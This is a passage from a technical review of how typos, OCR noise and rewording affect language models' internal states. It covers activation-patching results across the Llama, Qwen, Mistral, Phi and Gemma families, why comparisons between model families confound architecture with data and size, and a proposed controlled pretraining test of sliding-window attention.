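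The figures may therefore be the share of problems in which divergence shrank, rather than the average amount by which it shrank. If so, Phi-3.5's recovery rate for typos would mean that divergence shrank in 39.5% of problems, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3-8B. The two models would still differ clearly, but Phi-3.5 would suppress the damage less reliably than the label implies.

The patterns seem stable for a given model. When Labiosa and colleagues repeated the measurement on a multiple-choice exam and a set of reasoning puzzles, the curve across layers kept nearly the same shape (a correlation above 0.95), though they checked this only for Phi-3.5 and Mistral. The contrast between Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B also held with three new kinds of typing error. Divergence in the final layer was 0.016 to 0.023 for Phi-3.5 and 0.066 to 0.105 for Llama-3-8B, four to five times as high.

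Under these errors, Llama-3-8B's states moved further than Phi-3.5's, but it kept more of its correct answers, though on a different set of problems. Late accumulation is therefore not a reliable sign of fragility, nor is suppression a reliable sign of robustness.

Within a single model, divergence is somewhat related to failure, but mainly in the deep layers. In Phi-3.5, for most corruptions, the problems the model failed after corruption and the ones it still solved had about the same divergence through layer 14. Near the end of the network, the failed problems diverged more, usually by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. In the other four models, this difference was also concentrated in the deep layers.

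*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* offers some independent support for the split between Gemma and the growing models. It finds typo neurons in different places in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen, at least when the text has only one typo.

### Varying size within a family

Labiosa and colleagues tried to separate these patterns from model family by measuring Qwen2.5 and Llama models of several sizes. They divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third. A ratio above 1 means that divergence grows with depth.

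| Model | Typos | OCR noise | Case changes | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.65 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.19 | 3.40 | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.20 | 4.88 | 3.17 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.90 | 5.86 | 5.24 | 5.29 |

The ratio rose with size for every kind of corruption in both families, which is good evidence that the strength of the pattern is not fixed within a family. The Llama comparison is weaker than the Qwen one because it has only two points, from different releases. The small Llama also has few layers, so each third covers only five or six.

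However, size can't explain why the five models fall into two groups. Gemma-2-9B is larger than all three models in which divergence grows. Size also isn't the only influence on the ratio, since Llama-3-8B has a much higher ratio than Qwen2.5-14B.

The scans don't establish what role architecture plays because the Qwen2.5 models share most of their design. Comparing them mainly shows the effect of size, whereas a test of architecture would have to change the design while keeping size the same. Labiosa and colleagues didn't scan Phi or Gemma, and none of the models they scanned moved from one pattern to the other. They write that the scans reduce but don't eliminate the confound between pattern and family, and they call for an experiment that varies architecture and size independently.

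Another study of the same five families illustrates how little a split among five models can show. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how models represent numbers. In all of them, the hidden states for numbers on either side of 10 were further apart than the numerical difference predicted, but only Gemma and Qwen could also report whether a number had one digit or more. Cacioli calls this difference a property of the architecture.

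Cacioli's result groups Gemma with Qwen, and Phi with Llama and Mistral. Labiosa and colleagues' result groups Gemma with Phi, and Qwen with Llama and Mistral. One design feature could hardly explain both groupings, and with so few models, some feature may match either grouping by chance.

Garg and Beck provide another example of training that changes a model's robustness without changing its design. They trained a small ten-layer model with attention but no feed-forward blocks to continue number sequences. At first, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers in a sequence were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. Its output also responded more nearly in proportion to the size of the disturbance. However, results from a model this small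 may not apply to Llama or Qwen.

### Putting clean states back

In activation patching, the researcher can copy clean states into any chosen set of positions *P* in a layer *L*:

$$\tilde{h}^{(L)}_t = \begin{cases} h^{(L)}_{\text{clean},\,t} & \text{if } t \in P \\ h^{(L)}_{\text{corrupted},\,t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The patching recovery is the share of failed problems that the model then gets right. (This is unrelated to the recovery rate for divergence above.)

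If *P* includes every position, all the layers above *L* receive exactly what they would have received from the clean text, so a successful patch is weak evidence about layer *L* itself. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches these states only at the last position before the model makes its choice. If *P* includes only some positions, the positions in the clean and corrupted texts have to match, which typos often prevent.

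Patching can mislead even when the texts line up. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that a patch can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and that some of the resulting effects are spurious. Results also vary with how success is measured and which corruption method is used, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

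Labiosa and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the states in all layers at once. This should return the model to its behaviour on clean text and recover every failed problem. If it doesn't, the patching procedure isn't working properly on that model. They treated results as reliable only when this control recovered at least 80% of the failures.

| Model | Recovery when patching all layers |
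|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | at most 65%, unstable |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

Only two of the five models in the main comparison passed. Patching a single layer worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-14B, a later addition, also passed. Patching its layer 23, about halfway through the network, recovered 82% of its failures, almost as many as patching all 48 layers. Patching only the last layer recovered 26%.

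Some of these recoveries in Qwen2.5-14B probably depended little on clean information. When Labiosa and colleagues inserted random noise instead of clean states, the model still recovered 20.5% of its failures. This may have happened because a model that is close to the right answer can return to it after almost any disturbance.

### Where states diverge and where patching helps

In Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, patching tended to help least in the layers where states diverged most. Labiosa and colleagues ranked the layers by each measure and found correlations of −0.72 and −0.88, respectively. The correlation was also negative in Mistral (−0.75), but Mistral failed the all-layer control. Gemma (0.39) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.03) also failed the control and showed no clear relationship.

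Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so each of these correlations is based on the equivalent of only about three to five independent layers. Part of the correlation in Llama-3-8B may also come from how patching works. Patching an early layer changes the input to every layer above it, while patching a late one leaves most of the network corrupted. Patching will therefore tend to help less in later layers, and divergence in Llama-3-8B also grows with depth.

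The same explanation doesn't work for Phi-3.5. If both divergence and the benefit of patching are largest in the early layers, their correlation should be positive, but it is −0.88. This could happen if divergence spikes at the very start, drops sharply and then climbs, because a rank correlation gives little weight to one extreme layer. Phi-3.5 would then resemble Llama-3-8B through most of its depth, despite the different names given to their patterns.

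Patching was also a poor guide to repair in all three models. Adapters did the most harm in layers 5 to 9 of Llama-3-8B, layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5 and layers 8 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, adapters in those layers lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 5.3 and 7.8 points, respectively. Adapters at the end of the network raised that accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points across the three models.

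The likely reason is that an adapter stays in place for every input. On clean text, it disturbs its own layer and every layer above it, so an early adapter can do more harm. Patching inserts exactly the right state for one input, which no adapter can do. Phi-3.5 has the opposite divergence pattern from the other two models, but adapters did the most damage at similar depths in all three.

### An "architectural divide" between Llama, Mistral and Qwen

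Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used patching to compare families directly in *Fragile Reasoning*. They altered 677 grade-school maths problems by changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". The spelling stayed correct, so this tests sensitivity to wording, not to corrupted text. They counted an answer as flipped if the model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

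For each model, the researchers took 60 flipped problems and, one layer at a time, patched the positions where the original and altered texts had different tokens. They also tried removing a feed-forward block by setting its output to zero.

| Model | Flipped, new names | Flipped, new number format | Recovered by patching | Recovered by removing a feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
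| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues describe the patching results as a stark architectural divide. In their view, damage in Llama passes through a bottleneck where a patch can stop it, while damage in Mistral and Qwen spreads along many parallel routes.

The paper supports this by trying to repair the models. Adding a fixed correction to the internal states rescued 12.2% of Llama's flipped problems (27 of 222), 7.2% of Qwen's (14 of 195) and 5.2% of Mistral's. This matches the predicted order, but the difference between Llama and Qwen is small enough that chance could explain it.

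Whether damage grows depends on the problem as well as on the model. Han and colleagues converted the state at each layer into a prediction for the next token and compared these predictions for the original and altered problems. In all three models, the predictions began to differ one to three layers earlier, on average, for problems that flipped than for problems that didn't. In Mistral, flipped problems diverged about 1.7 times as much as stable ones at layer 4 and 9.9 times as much at the last layer.

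### Whether the divide reflects architecture

Some of the divide may reflect how well patching works on each model rather than how damage spreads. In the all-layer control, patching every layer recovered 90% of failures in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral. Han and colleagues' patches worked in Llama-3-8B, the model in which patching works best in general.

This inference draws on two different experiments, and it can't explain everything. A ceiling of 67% would still allow about 40 recoveries out of 60, but there were none. The experiments also corrupt the text differently, one changing spelling and the other wording. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching traces only what differs between the clean and corrupted texts. But if the method fails on a third of Qwen's problems even when every layer is clean, the result of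 0 of 60 needs its own all-layer control before anyone can attribute it to parallel routes.

The absence of any rescues from patching is also suspicious because cruder disturbances have returned Qwen models to the right answer. Removing a feed-forward block from Qwen2.5-7B, which restores no clean information, rescued 29 of the 60 problems. In Labiosa and colleagues' test of the larger Qwen2.5-14B, random noise rescued a fifth. Careful patches at 28 different layers should occasionally succeed by luck, so their complete failure suggests that they either barely changed the model's computation or broke its output.

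Misaligned text could produce this result. If a new name has more tokens than the old one, every later word shifts, and a patch may insert the state of the wrong word. Mistral has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so it probably splits more names into pieces than Llama-3 does. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is larger than Llama-3's, so this can't explain Qwen's result.

Mistral's flip rate also raises doubts about the failures themselves. Han and colleagues report flips as a share of all pairs, though only problems that a model first solved can flip. Mistral version 0.2 flipped on 63.1% of the problems with a new number format, but its successor, version 0.3, solved only 59.6% of clean problems in Labiosa and colleagues' tests. Unless version 0.2 did much better, writing "5 dollars" for "$5" would have made it fail almost every problem it had first solved.

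A scoring fault, such as an output limit that cuts off solutions, seems at least as plausible. If Mistral hadn't reliably solved the original versions of some of these problems, restoring the original states couldn't produce the right answer to them.

Studies with better-aligned texts don't show such a divide. Garg and Beck patched only pairs in which the clean and corrupted prompts had the same number of tokens. In all five models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, patching the corrupted positions had the larger effect in early layers, and patching the rest of the text did in later ones. This could also limit Han and colleagues' method in any model, because patching only the changed words comes too late once their effect has moved to other positions. Garg and Beck measured how much the correct answer's score changed, not how many failures patching fixed, so their result doesn't directly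 contradict the 0 of 60.

Results within the Qwen family are also evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Qwen2.5-14B passed the all-layer control that Qwen2.5-7B failed, and patching one of its layers could fix most failures. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar effect of size in Qwen3 on another task. It patched the last word of a line of verse to change the model's choice of rhyme for the next line. This had almost no effect in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but the peak effect rose from 0.48 at 4 billion to 0.74 at 32 billion.

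Differences in how the three models' tokenizers split numbers also match Han and colleagues' divide exactly. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B's tokenizer, like Qwen's, makes each digit a separate token. The token lists in Cacioli's study show that Llama-3-8B's tokenizer instead encodes "10" as one token.

Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens can change what researchers find in a model's internal states. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested whether the digits of a three-digit sum could be read from a model's states just before it wrote the answer. In Llama-3, all three digits were readable, because the model has to produce them as one token. In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, only the first digit was readable with high accuracy.

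In Han and colleagues' experiment, patching one position could therefore restore a whole number in Llama but only one digit in Mistral or Qwen. This too is an inference, since nobody has tested whether digit splitting affects patching. Digit splitting is probably not the full explanation, because Phi-3.5 also splits numbers into digits, and patching all of its layers recovered every failure. Researchers could test the idea by giving Llama-3-8B the same problems with each digit as a separate token and checking whether patching still recovers 43 of 60.

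## Why comparing families cannot isolate one component, and which experiments can

Digit splitting fits Han and colleagues' results, but so do several other explanations, and this is typical of comparisons between families. A model's robustness to a given corruption, *R*, depends on many things at once:

$$R = f(T, A, O, D, N, P, S)$$

Here *T* is the tokenizer, *A* the attention design, *O* the rest of the architecture, *D* the training data, *N* the model size and *P* the post-training. *S* is the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Released models from different families usually differ in all seven, so comparing them can't show what changing the attention design alone would do.

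If the effects add up, the 26-point gap between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on shuffled maths problems is the sum of seven unknown numbers. Attention could account for all 26 points or for none. It could even give Llama a 10-point advantage, with training data giving Qwen a 36-point advantage.

More families help only if their features vary independently. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, the GPT-2 models lack both grouped queries and rotary encoding, and the Qwen2.5 models have both. Let *x* be 0 for GPT-2 and 1 for Qwen2.5. Then

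$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grouped}}\,x + \beta_{\text{rotary}}\,x = \beta_0 + (\beta_{\text{grouped}} + \beta_{\text{rotary}})\,x$$

The data determine only the sum of the two effects. If the sum is 10 points, then effects of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 25 and −15 all fit equally well. Adding a family with rotary encoding but no grouped queries would help separate them, but adding another size of GPT-2 wouldn't, because *x* would still be 0.

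Checkpoints from one family are therefore not independent evidence about the features they share. A standard formula estimates how many independent models *n* checkpoints are worth, if each family contributes *m* of them and two checkpoints from the same family have a correlation of ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If the correlation within families, ρ, were 0.8, Zhao and colleagues' 18 models, six from each of three families, would provide only as much information about the effect of a tokenizer or an attention design as 3.6 independent models. They provide more information about the effect of size, which varies within each family.

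The components' effects may also not be additive. Suppose a model scores 40% on corrupted text. A new tokenizer alone would raise this to 45%, a new attention design alone to 42%, and both together to 60%. The new attention design adds 2 points with the old tokenizer and 15 with the new one, so there is no single share of the 20-point gain that is due to attention.

### How easily a feature fits five models

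In two of the five models Labiosa and colleagues tested, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the effect of corruption on internal states shrinks with depth. Some design feature may well set these two apart from the other three by chance, so finding one would be weak evidence that it causes the shrinkage.

You can give five models two labels in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Two of these put every model in the same group, and the other 30 count each division twice, because swapping the labels changes nothing. That leaves 15 divisions. If all 15 are equally likely, a two-valued feature that has nothing to do with the pattern matches it with probability 1/15. With 20 independent features, the chance that at least one matches is

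$$1 - \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^{20} \approx 0.75$$

Ten models from ten families could be divided in 511 ways, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Both probabilities are rough, because developers copy each other's designs and the features aren't independent.

The next table compares some known features with the actual division. A dash again means that the entry is open.

| Feature | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Fits the division? |
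|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion | no |
| Layers | 32 | – | 32 | – | 28 | no |
| Vocabulary | about 32,000 | about 256,000 | about 128,000 | about 33,000 | about 150,000 | no |
| Splits digits | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Grouped queries | – | yes | – | yes | yes | no |
| Rotary encoding | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
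| Base or tuned | tuned | base | tuned | tuned | tuned | no |
| Clean maths score | 85.4% | 64.8% | 78.4% | 59.6% | 89.0% | no |
| Sliding window | – | in every other layer | – | none | – | open |

Some features can't explain the differences in robustness, even though the table has gaps. For example, Gemma and Mistral both use grouped-query attention, so it can't account for a difference between them, whether or not Phi-3.5 uses it. Size and vocabulary can't explain the differences either, because Phi-3.5 is at one end of each range and Gemma is at the other.

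The sliding window would be consistent with the differences in robustness if Phi-3.5 had one and Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 didn't. But Gemma's window is far longer than a maths problem, so it could affect robustness only through training.

Combining features makes it easy to match the division between the models. For example, the rule "under 5 billion parameters or not instruction-tuned" picks out exactly Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B. Few people would take this rule seriously as a cause, but no single architectural feature could fit the division better.

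A training feature may fit as well. Google trained Gemma-2-9B to imitate a larger model's predictions, and Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on model-written text, so both learned from another model in some sense. But other developers also use model-written text, so whether the feature fits depends on how you define it.

### Regression across many released models

The cheapest way to cover more families is to use existing models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It includes only base models, which removes post-training as a confound, and records each model's architecture and what its developer disclosed about the training data.

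Liu and colleagues estimated the makeup of the training data from the model's output when developers had disclosed little about it. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model using an empty prompt and sorted them into types such as web text, code and books. For models with known training data, the share of web text in the output correlated strongly with the share in the data (0.92). Finer features of style correlated less well, so counting the misspellings in a model's output might be a poor way to estimate how many its training data contained.

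They then used these features to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. The extra features reduced the average error by 3% to 28% compared with predictions from model size and amount of training text alone. On grade-school maths, the error fell from 6.0 to 5.1 points. Most of the influential features concerned scale or data. Among the other architectural features, normalisation type and position encoding had a significant effect on some benchmarks.

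Comparing released models may overstate the benefit of an unusual design, because developers are more likely to release a model with such a design if it does well. Liu and colleagues corrected for a related bias, in which the noisiest estimates tend to look the largest. After this correction, rotary encoding was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points of accuracy and grouped-query attention with a less certain gain of about 3.4 points.

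Even these small gains may not come from the architecture. The analysis adjusted for model size and the amount of training text, but not for what the text contained. Grouped-query attention is fairly recent, so models that use it probably also tend to be trained on newer and better data. Liu and colleagues call their results observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They trained models with 460 million parameters to check two findings about data, and the findings largely held up, but they ran no such check on architecture.

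The benchmarks also contained no deliberate corruption. Repeating the analysis with typos would take fairly little compute, since it needs no new models. It should test each prediction on a family that the regression hasn't seen, because predicting Qwen2.5-14B from Qwen2.5-7B is weak evidence about architecture. Regression still couldn't separate features that always occur together, however many models have them. An average error of 5 points on clean maths is also as large as many of the differences between families on text with typos.

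### Contrasts within a family

Comparing two versions of one model also takes little effort and avoids some of the differences between families. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B differ in their use of sliding windows, but they also differ in rotary base and, in the studies above, in tuning. Comparing tuned versions of both would still leave the difference in rotary base and any undisclosed changes in training.

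The model card mentions only one change from version 0.2 to version 0.3, a larger vocabulary, so this comparison looks cleaner. But the vocabulary grew by just 768 tokens, or 2.4%, so the comparison would probably show almost nothing even if tokenizers matter a great deal.

Comparing sizes within a family, as Labiosa and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, likewise reveals nothing about the features that every size shares.

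### Changing one component of a trained model

Researchers don't have to wait for a developer to change only one thing. They can change a component of a trained model themselves. The attention mask is the easiest to change because it has no parameters. You take a model without a sliding window, add a window to some of its layers, and run it with and without the window on clean and corrupted text. The effect on robustness is the difference between the two drops in accuracy:

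$$E = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}})_{\text{window}} - (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}})_{\text{full}}$$

A positive *E* means that corruption does more harm when the window is in place. The clean scores are needed because a window can lower accuracy on any long text, even an uncorrupted one. *E* has to be exactly zero on texts shorter than the window, which provides a check that the code works.

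This experiment needs little compute, but it answers a narrow question. Some heads in the original model may rely on distant text, and the window suddenly blocks their access to it. A model trained with the window from the start might have learned to manage without that text.

Further training would let the model adapt to the window, but it may not recover without a lot of training, which would also teach it from much new text. The original model therefore needs the same extra training without the window, as a comparison.

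Tokenizers are harder to replace because the model has no vectors for the new tokens, so researchers have to create them and train at least that part of the model. Zhuo et al. and Zheng et al. avoided this by making the existing tokenizer split words into smaller pieces that were already in its vocabulary. This method can't show how the model would perform with whole-word tokens from a different tokenizer.

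### A similar dispute about image models

Researchers in image recognition had a similar dispute a few years ago. ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, use small filters, while vision transformers use attention to relate image patches to each other. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues compared existing checkpoints of both kinds and found that transformers with enough training data were generally at least as robust as ResNets.

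Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that comparisons like this were unfair because researchers had compared a ResNet with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and had trained the two kinds of model differently. They instead compared a transformer with 22 million parameters to a ResNet with 25 million. Both trained on the same images for the same number of passes, and both classified about 77% of clean images correctly.

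Bai and colleagues then added parts of the transformer's design or training recipe to the ResNet. In the table, "activation function" means a simple function that a network applies to its internal values, and "augmentation" means altering or mixing the training images. For the first test, both models had also trained on attacked images.

| Test | Transformer | ResNet | ResNet after borrowing | What it borrowed |
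|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes by an attacker | 40.3% | 32.3% | 40.3% | activation function |
| Patches pasted in by an attacker | 47.7% | 19.7% | 52.4% | augmentation |
| Difficult natural photographs | 12.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% | augmentation, learning-rate schedule |
| Images with altered textures | 13.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% | augmentation, learning-rate schedule |
| Common corruptions (error score, lower is better) | 48.0 | 57.9 | 52.3 | augmentation, learning-rate schedule |

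The transformer's advantage against attackers disappeared. For pixel changes, that advantage had come from one component of the architecture, the activation function, and not from attention. The transformer stayed ahead on the other three tests.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe was not the key to these remaining gaps and credited the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture. Their own figures suggest that training mattered more than they concluded. The better recipe closed 34% of the gap on difficult photographs, 53% on altered textures and 57% on common corruptions.

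Their work also shows that training two models with the same recipe isn't always fair. The ResNet scored only 4.5% on difficult photographs when trained with the transformer's entire recipe, less than when trained with only the best parts of it. This is probably in part because the transformer's optimizer, the rule for updating a model's weights, didn't suit the ResNet.

The same thing can happen with language models. When Labiosa and colleagues trained repair adapters for several models at a shared learning rate, Mistral looked exceptionally fragile because its adapters lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 4 to 19 points, depending on the layers. When they retrained one of these adapters at a fifth of the learning rate, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

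Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested whether attention was responsible for transformers' robustness. Because transformers differ from ResNets in more than attention, the researchers added some of the transformers' other features to convolutional networks. They cut the input into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged the filters, and removed some activation and normalisation layers. They trained all the versions below with the transformer's recipe and kept computation about equal.

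| Network | Clean images | Altered textures | Common corruptions (error score) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 29.1% |
| Convolutional network | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 29.1% |
| The same with patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 32.0% |
| The same with all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 33.0% |

Patches alone closed the entire gap on altered textures and 79% of the gap on common corruptions. With all three changes, a network without attention beat the transformer on every robustness test. The results also depended on how each change was made. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels slightly increased the error on common corruptions, and in some networks, removing the wrong activation layers lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 10 points.

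This result also undermined an earlier argument that attention explains the transformer's robustness. Bai and colleagues had trained a ResNet to imitate the transformer's answers, and it had stayed much less robust, which suggested that the advantage came from something only a transformer could have. But when Wang and colleagues trained their modified convolutional networks the same way, the networks became more robust than the transformer they were imitating.

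The claim that transformers handle unusual images better than ordinary ResNets therefore held up, at least for models of this size. The claims about resistance to attacks did not, and neither did the idea that robustness to unusual images requires attention. Attention may still contribute to robustness inside transformers, since Wang and colleagues didn't remove it from one. Their larger filters also resemble attention in letting a network combine information from more distant parts of an image.

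A component's benefit can also depend on the kind of robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a network whose first stage uses overlapping filters withstood adversarial attacks better than one that first cuts the image into patches, although both beat a standard ResNet. Similarly, a component that helps a language model read typos might not help with invisible characters.

### Controlled pretraining and random seeds

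Training every model from scratch gives the strongest evidence, because researchers can then vary one component and hold the data and the rest of the architecture fixed. *TokSuite* did this for tokenizers. The main drawback is cost, which a common rule of thumb puts at

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 400 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 140 times as many operations.

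Researchers also have to train each design more than once, because two runs of the same design can turn out differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied this using Pythia, a set of open models from the research group EleutherAI. It covered five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that differed only in their random seed.

Average accuracy was mostly stable from one seed to the next, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

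$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models of identical design can therefore get similar scores while giving different answers to more than a third of the questions. Larger models would probably agree more because they get more answers right.

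Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both trained models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If a fifth of runs at that size go wrong like this, a comparison of two designs with one run each has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten runs at that size.

Van der Wal and colleagues didn't test typos, so their results don't show how much robustness varies between seeds. They released their checkpoints, so someone could measure this without training anything. They also mention ten Llama-2-7B models that other researchers trained from different seeds, but those checkpoints are not public. The best available figure is the 3-point spread across *TokSuite*'s three runs with the Llama tokenizer. So a difference of 2 or 3 points between two designs, each trained once, could easily be due to the seed.

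### Whether results from small models carry over

Most groups can run controlled pretraining only on small models, and conclusions drawn from small models can be wrong for large ones. The clearest example is the comparison of image models by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. With about 1.3 million training images, transformers were less robust to common corruptions than ResNets of similar size, and making them larger didn't help. With 12.8 million images, most of the transformers became more robust. With about 300 million, they beat the ResNets on most corruptions, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

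A careful experiment with the smallest dataset would have found that the transformer design hurts robustness to corruptions, which was true for that dataset but not for the models people wanted to understand. The amount of training data matters as well as the number of parameters, so results from a larger model trained on little text may be no more reliable.

More encouragingly, the internal representations of the small Pythia models developed in much the same way at all five sizes. However, only models below 410 million parameters lost accuracy late in training, and only the largest size had outlier runs.

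Wang and colleagues also scaled up their convolutional networks to about four times the compute, and three of the four versions still beat a transformer with similar compute on every robustness test. But they used a different training recipe for the larger convolutional networks, so this comparison no longer isolates the architecture.

For language models, a sensible compromise is to repeat an experiment at two or three sizes and check whether the effect grows, shrinks or changes direction. If it shrinks steadily with size, it probably won't explain a gap between models with 30 and 70 billion parameters. If it stays the same from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, that is some reason to expect it in larger models, though the image results show it isn't proof.

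### A test of sliding-window attention

Sliding-window attention is a good candidate for controlled pretraining. Because a window adds no parameters, models with and without one can start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order. The test below would show whether training with a window makes a model more robust to typos.

The experiment would use 16 models with 1 billion parameters and 24 layers, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text. Eight would use full attention in every layer. The other eight would limit attention to a window of 256 tokens in five of every six layers. Gemma 3 uses the same ratio with a longer window. The training sequences should be 4,096 tokens long, so that the window blocks a large part of the text during training. Training all 16 models would take about 6,700 hours on one H100.

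The experiment should train one model of each design with each of eight random seeds. Before training, researchers should measure how much typo robustness varies between the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters, and add seeds if it varies more than expected. They should choose the learning rate separately for each design, based only on how well the models predict clean text, so that neither design is trained at a rate that suits the other better.

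The robustness test should use at least 2,000 easy multiple-choice science questions, since models this small solve few maths problems. Zhao and colleagues' program can add realistic keyboard typos to 10% and 30% of words, and every model should get the same corrupted questions. Each question has to fit within 256 tokens even with typos, so that the window blocks nothing during the test. Any difference between the designs then comes from what the models learned. As a check, running the full-attention models with the window switched on should give identical answers.

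A second set of questions should place the necessary information about 1,000 tokens before the question. If the window makes typos more harmful only on this set, the likely reason is that it blocks access to useful text, not that it changed how the model learned to process words.

**Metric.** For each model, compute *L*, the share of its clean accuracy that it loses at a typo rate of 30%. Then average the difference between the two designs over the eight seeds:

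$$E = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{s=1}^{8}\left(L_s^{\text{window}} - L_s^{\text{full}}\right)$$

If *L* varies between seeds by about 1.5 points, as the three *TokSuite* runs suggest, the 95% confidence interval for *E* will be about ±1.8 points. Starting both designs from the same weights may narrow the interval. If the two designs differ noticeably in clean accuracy, it helps to report the drop in percentage points as well.

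If training with a window meaningfully improves layers' ability to combine nearby tokens, the models with a window should lose at least 3 fewer points of their accuracy on the short questions than the models without one, so *E* should be −3 or lower.

A confidence interval for *E* entirely above −3 would refute this prediction for models of this size. If *E* were 0.5, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3, training with a window might still affect robustness slightly, but too little to account for a gap like the 6 points between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the *TokSuite* questions.
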